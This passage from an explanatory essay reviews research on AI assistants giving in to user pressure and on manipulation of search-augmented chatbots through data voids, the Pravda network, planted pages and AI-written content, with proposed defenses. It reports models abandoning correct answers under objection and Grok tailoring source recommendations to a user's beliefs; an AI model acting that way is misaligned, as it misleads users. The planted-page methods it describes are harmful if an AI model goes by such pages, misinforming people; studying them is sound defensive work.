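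About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. If about a third of the correct answers changed in total, roughly a quarter of them changed as soon as the user disagreed. That is a lot, since the user had offered no argument.

A study from July seems to contradict this. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied how much doubt the user expressed. None gave false balance when the user was skeptical. On climate, Llama responded to skepticism with nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus. Mistral hardly reacted, and its internal activity suggests that it barely registered the skepticism.

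The two studies tested models in different situations. In Cheon's main test, the user expressed doubt in the question itself, so the model had no earlier answer to give up. When Cheon extended the conversation to five rounds of growing pressure, Llama became less firm about climate facts but firmer in rebutting myths. On vaccines, its rebuttals weakened even in the single-question test. Cheon also mainly counted assertive and hedging phrases, and an answer can become more assertive without becoming more accurate.

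How often a model gives in to a user also depends on how easily it can check the claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A user pushed a wrong answer three times. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, and in 48% of those about logic puzzles where refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

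Most of the models that gave in on hard puzzles seem to have been unable to solve them. They adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. Two models also took the test with reasoning set to maximum, and neither adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle or an equation.

Yang and colleagues agree with the UNESCO report about when models give way, since 84% of the final concessions first appeared after the first push, but they disagree about how often it happens. UNESCO's questions may have been harder to check, and a fall in accuracy may include answers that turned vague, which Yang and colleagues wouldn't count. The question of 2 g or 3 g of sodium is even harder to check than a long puzzle, because reasoning can't replace the missing trial.

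Some tests may also exaggerate the effect of pressure. Kirsten and colleagues found that answers can change within minutes even when no one argues. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that several earlier tests had no pressure-free control, so they couldn't separate such changes from those caused by pressure.

Short tests can understate how often assistants give way under pressure. *SPINE* (2026) applied pressure for 25 turns. In one of its two scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 had given way in 9% of conversations after five turns and in 21% by the end, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had given way in 30% and 55%.

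The most recent test, from December, had the most reassuring results but was also the smallest. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on three false climate claims, with the same three kinds of pressure as in the UNESCO report. None of them changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free logged-out version of ChatGPT stopped repeating this in five of nine conversations, four of which involved a user who claimed to be a climate scientist.

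Nine conversations per assistant are too few to establish much. An assistant that gives way a quarter of the time would still hold firm in all nine about one time in 13. Illingworth also points out that UNESCO published no results by model for this experiment, so readers can't tell how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini did.

The user is wrong in all of these tests, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. It would also ignore a user who had found a real mistake. If a user objects to the official salt limit and cites PURE, an assistant should look up the study, acknowledge what it found and explain the problem with its urine samples. If the user says "I'm a cardiologist", the assistant shouldn't change its answer, because it can't verify the claim and a cardiologist could cite a study instead.

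An assistant's choice of whom to trust shouldn't depend on who is asking, either. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports on a test in which the campaign group Global Witness posed as users with different beliefs. When a user with conventional views asked whom to trust on climate, Grok named climate scientists and journalists. It gave a user with conspiratorial views a list that included people known for spreading climate misinformation. According to the test's entry in the AI Incident Database, Grok described their history of being "censored" as a "red flag for truth". This reverses Goldman's criteria by treating rejection by experts as a credential.

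### Signals an assistant can use today

Longino's work suggests what is probably the most useful sign of credible dissent: an exchange between a claim's critics and defenders in the specialist literature. An assistant can find such an exchange without deciding who won it, and nearly all viXra papers would fail this test.

An assistant can also check whether the people behind a claim have published in that field, a test that would have counted against Pauling's claims about cancer. Counting supporters is useful once the assistant has traced their views to separate examinations of the evidence. Funding statements are easy to find but seldom settle whether a claim is credible. Track records are good evidence about weather forecasters, whose forecasts are tested every day, but poor evidence about nutrition researchers.

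These signs take time to appear, so they fail for new work. A correct and important paper from last week has no published replies, and neither does a bad one. In a very small field, critics may never get around to writing any. An assistant should then say that it can't judge, and why:

> The authors work in this field, but I couldn't find any comments on the study from other specialists, so I can't tell you yet whether they take it seriously.

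In an established dispute, the assistant can often repeat the judgment of a recent systematic review and attribute it. On salt, for example, it can report that reviewers distrust the PURE study's measurements. If the user then asks whether 2 g of sodium a day is better than 3 g for a healthy person, the assistant should say that it can't tell, and that specialists can't settle the question without a trial either.

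## Whether obscure sources can be used without inviting manipulation

Someone cutting down on salt in an American town of 900 people might ask an assistant how much sodium is in the tap water. The town's water utility can probably answer that, while the WHO and the PURE researchers can't. Hardly anyone opens the utility's water quality report, but the utility has to produce one every year, and many such reports list sodium. If the figure were 250 mg per liter, drinking two liters a day would use up a quarter of the WHO limit.

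Other little-known sources contain information that famous sites lack. Specialist blogs sometimes catch problems that journals miss. In 2021 the behavioral scientists who run the blog Data Colada published evidence that a well-known study of honesty rested on fabricated data, and the journal then retracted it. Theses describe failed experiments that never became articles, and small journals publish surveys of one region's plants or wells. Some findings first appear in languages other than English, such as the structure of the malaria drug artemisinin, which Chinese researchers published in a Chinese-language journal in 1977.

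AI search seems fairly good at finding pages that people would miss. According to *SourceBench* (2026), most of the good sources behind AI answers did not appear in the first five pages of Google's results. But an AI system may find a page because it used a better query, so these sources aren't necessarily obscure.

### Data voids

If only one page answers a question, whoever writes that page controls the answer. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced the term "data void" for a search topic with so little material that a few pages can dominate the results. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their examples. In one, people posted false claims blaming left-wing groups for the November 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, before officials had released any information. Voids also form around old terms that serious writers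 have dropped and new terms they never used.

With $m$ planted pages and $h$ honest ones on a topic, the planted share is

$$\frac{m}{m+h}.$$

Ten planted pages among 190 honest ones make up 5% of the total. If there is only one honest page, they make up 91%.

Manipulation through obscure sources is a greater risk with assistants than with lists of links. Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent who asks whether "Ulvexa", an invented supplement, is safe for a child. A results page would show a few odd sites and no hospital or health agency, which would be a useful warning. An assistant may turn the same sites into a confident paragraph without telling the parent how little it found.

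Models are also bad at concluding that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models almost always declined to answer when every retrieved document indicated that no answer existed. But such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, and few people write pages saying that, for example, a supplement doesn't exist.

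### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. An assistant that favored sites just because they were little known would favor these too.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Moscow-based news network a third of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, conclude that the network publishes for AI models rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

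According to the full text in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard put 15 false claims to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Analysts counted an answer as misinformation even if it added a caution.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers with links warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, though a third of them presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

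The two studies' results are closer than the figures of a third and 5% suggest. The chatbots NewsGuard tested linked to Pravda articles in 56 of 450 answers (12%), compared with 8% in the other study. The studies differ mainly on how often chatbots endorsed the claims, which depends heavily on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The social media app had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda links for that question.

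NewsGuard did not break down its published results by type of prompt. Its total could, for example, combine a 5% rate of false claims on neutral questions with an average of 48% on the other two types. So both studies' results could be accurate for the questions they used.

Wording doesn't explain everything, since four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested also answered yes to a neutral question about whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. Timing may also matter, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, when news coverage of the false claims could have filled some of the voids. In an informal retest that November, UTS (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

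Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids. All 34 answers with such links came in response to narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came in response to claims that major news outlets had debunked. This is decent evidence about what chatbots retrieve but weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a false claim could repeat it without any link. The evidence is also limited because almost all the links came from Copilot and the researchers used only 13 questions, though they asked them repeatedly.

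The two explanations call for different remedies. If the network has corrupted training data, developers need to filter that data, whereas fixing a data void requires publishing reliable pages on the topic. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids whether or not it targets them.

Later audits tested a wider range of propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of the 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

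In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested AI responses to 50 lurid claims from a fake human rights organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 17% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 52% rejected them, and 31% discussed the topic without revealing what the organization was. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers.

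The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, reported the highest figure. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious | Repeating a false claim | 34% |
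| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Broad and narrow claims | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| FDD, March 2026 | Global conflicts | State-aligned propaganda appearing | 57% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one fake organization | Endorsing a claim or treating it as legitimate | 17% |

These figures don't form a trend, because each audit counted something different. Citing a state outlet isn't always a mistake. For example, an answer about what the Russian government claims should probably link to the Russian government.

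### Experiments with planted pages

Audits of existing propaganda can't easily show which page caused an answer, so some people have planted a page of their own. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes announcing on his personal website that he was the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A Business Insider reporter then published an article claiming the title for herself, but the AI answer still named Germain. He suspects that his own BBC article about the hoax helped, although it explained that the claim was false.

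In an earlier hoax, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition and in early 2024 posted two blog entries and two preprints (papers that nobody has peer-reviewed) about it. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. At least one of the preprints included an explicit statement that it was made up. Some scientists also read carelessly and cited the preprints.

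Those chatbots are long out of date, but controlled tests published in October 2026 found much the same weakness. Guerra and colleagues published one page on each of 56 harmless invented topics, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, and 22% of all answers used it without any warning. A skeptical tone made little difference to how often the page appeared, but 41% of the answers that used it then included a warning, compared with 16% for neutral questions.

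The 31% figure applies only to people who already have a reason to ask about the invented topic. Someone who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming Ulvexa would be much less likely to get the planted page.

The least visible pages in that experiment never appeared in an answer. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, using a concept they had made up. Eight of ten AI search services cited the concept within a week, but their sources were posts on large platforms where anyone can publish. In related tests, articles on a self-hosted site got no citations.

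These results are discouraging for honest small sites. Preferring established sites kept out the most obscure fakes, but it would also keep out a specialist's new website. Someone spreading a falsehood can still post it on a big platform.

### Pages that AI wrote

Poor pages can fill the gap on a topic with few sources even if nobody plans to deceive, because AI makes them so easy to write. In a May 2026 audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos found that a few sites receive many of AI search's citations. They also ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% of them as AI-written, with the highest share for questions about the environment.

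Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* gives much higher figures for ChatGPT alone, 39% of cited pages in January 2026 and 43% in June. Most of Graphite's questions compared products, businesses or places, which are popular subjects for marketing copy. The June figure was 27.5% on more general questions. Graphite also used a different detector and counted pages that were only partly AI-written. The company sells search marketing, so it has a commercial interest in how assistants pick their sources.

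AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong. A clerk at the water utility could draft the yearly report with ChatGPT and still copy every measurement correctly. Graphite's simulations point to a different danger, which is that models prefer their own writing. One version works like this:

1. A model answers a question ten times, using real web pages.
2. The model turns one of those answers into an article.
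3. The article replaces one of the web pages, and the model answers the question ten more times.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Across three versions, 80% of Graphite's 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. When Graphite asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one streamer named in half of the first answers was in all of them after five rounds, and others had disappeared. Models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pages would predict, even after Graphite adjusted for quality. The answers didn't converge in control runs without model-written articles.

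The simulations exaggerate the speed of any real decline because they included no new human writing, and in two of the three versions the model always received its own articles. On the web, pages come from many people and many models, and a search engine may never retrieve a given model's work. Still, a small site with an unusual view may have to compete with an assistant's paraphrase of better-known pages.

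### Defenses and what they cost honest sites

The simplest defense is a list of banned sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites from its training data. Such a list does almost no harm to honest sites if its compilers identify the owners correctly. But NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding domains and that the same claims are available from the outlets it copies. A broader ban, for instance on all new websites, would block more propaganda but also many honest newcomers.

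An assistant could require a second source before repeating a claim from an obscure one. That would stop a single planted page but not a network of sites that copy one another, so the assistant also has to check that the sources are independent. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up from them.

Requiring a second source also harms honest sites the most. Suppose 1,000 questions each have only one relevant page, and 950 of those pages are correct and 50 are planted. The rule would block 50 false answers and 950 true ones. The assistant could never report the sodium in the town's tap water, since nobody else has measured it.

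It often works better to trace a claim to its origin and ask how the writer could know it. The water utility could know because it tested its own water. For Ulvexa, the assistant would find only the seller's page or a reference to a study that doesn't exist. For the invented eye condition, it would have found the preprints, and reading them would have shown that they were a joke.

Tracing a claim to its origin takes more searches and computing, but it is the only defense that can bring visitors to small sites, because the assistant can link to the site that did the work instead of the larger one that copied it. However, tracing is unfair to people who write from experience. A gardener who has grown tomatoes in the same valley for forty years may be right about the last frost without having any records to show.

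Naming the kind of source in the text, as in "according to the company that sells it", gives readers far more information than a numbered link. It would have helped with the 31% of answers in the Demos audit that left out what the organization was. But the assistant has to identify the source correctly. ISD found that ChatGPT had cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, so a label based on the web address would have been wrong.

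Labels can also put readers off good sources. "A personal blog" accurately describes the dietitian's website, but "a dietitian's website that links to the studies" is fairer and still short.

**Stricter rules where errors do more harm.** Let $p$ be the chance that a lone page is false, $B$ the benefit of passing on a true claim and $L$ the harm of passing on a false one. Repeating the claim does more good than harm on average if

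$$\frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With the invented 5% above, silence is the better choice only if a false answer would do more than 19 times as much harm as a true one would do good. That could easily be the case when someone asks whether a supplement is safe for a child, but almost never when they ask who won a village flower show. The chance that a page is false also varies. If half of the lone pages about new supplements were false, the assistant should stay silent whenever a false answer would do more harm than a true one would do good.

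The strict rule would burden honest sites about health and money the most. The dietitian would have to meet a higher standard than someone who writes about steam engines, even if she is just as careful. An assistant can limit this harm by applying the rule to individual claims instead of the whole site. Her explanation of how the salt dispute arose needs less checking than a claim about potassium dosage.

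**Saying that only one source was found.** This costs honest sites little, because the assistant still passes on what they wrote and can link to them. For the tap water, it might write:

> The town's water utility reported 250 mg of sodium per liter in its latest test. I couldn't find any other measurement.

For the supplement, it should say more:

> The only page I found about Ulvexa belongs to a company that sells it. I found no safety studies and nothing from a health agency, so I can't tell you whether it is safe for a child. I'd ask a doctor or pharmacist before using it.

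Current assistants seldom warn users that a source lacks corroboration. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only 27% of the answers that used a planted page contained any warning or hedge. But users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every answer, so the assistant should explain what corroboration is missing and omit the warning when only one source would be expected, as with the date of a parish fair.

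Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing planted falsehoods from niche or minority views may require human judgment. For ordinary questions, the assistant will have to use the defenses above and accept that it will sometimes trust planted falsehoods or dismiss genuine minority views.

Alyukov and colleagues also recommend filling the voids by supporting journalism and research on neglected subjects. Small specialist sites already do some of this work without support. If the dietitian closes her site because people read AI answers instead of visiting it, the next page on her subject may come from a company with something to sell.
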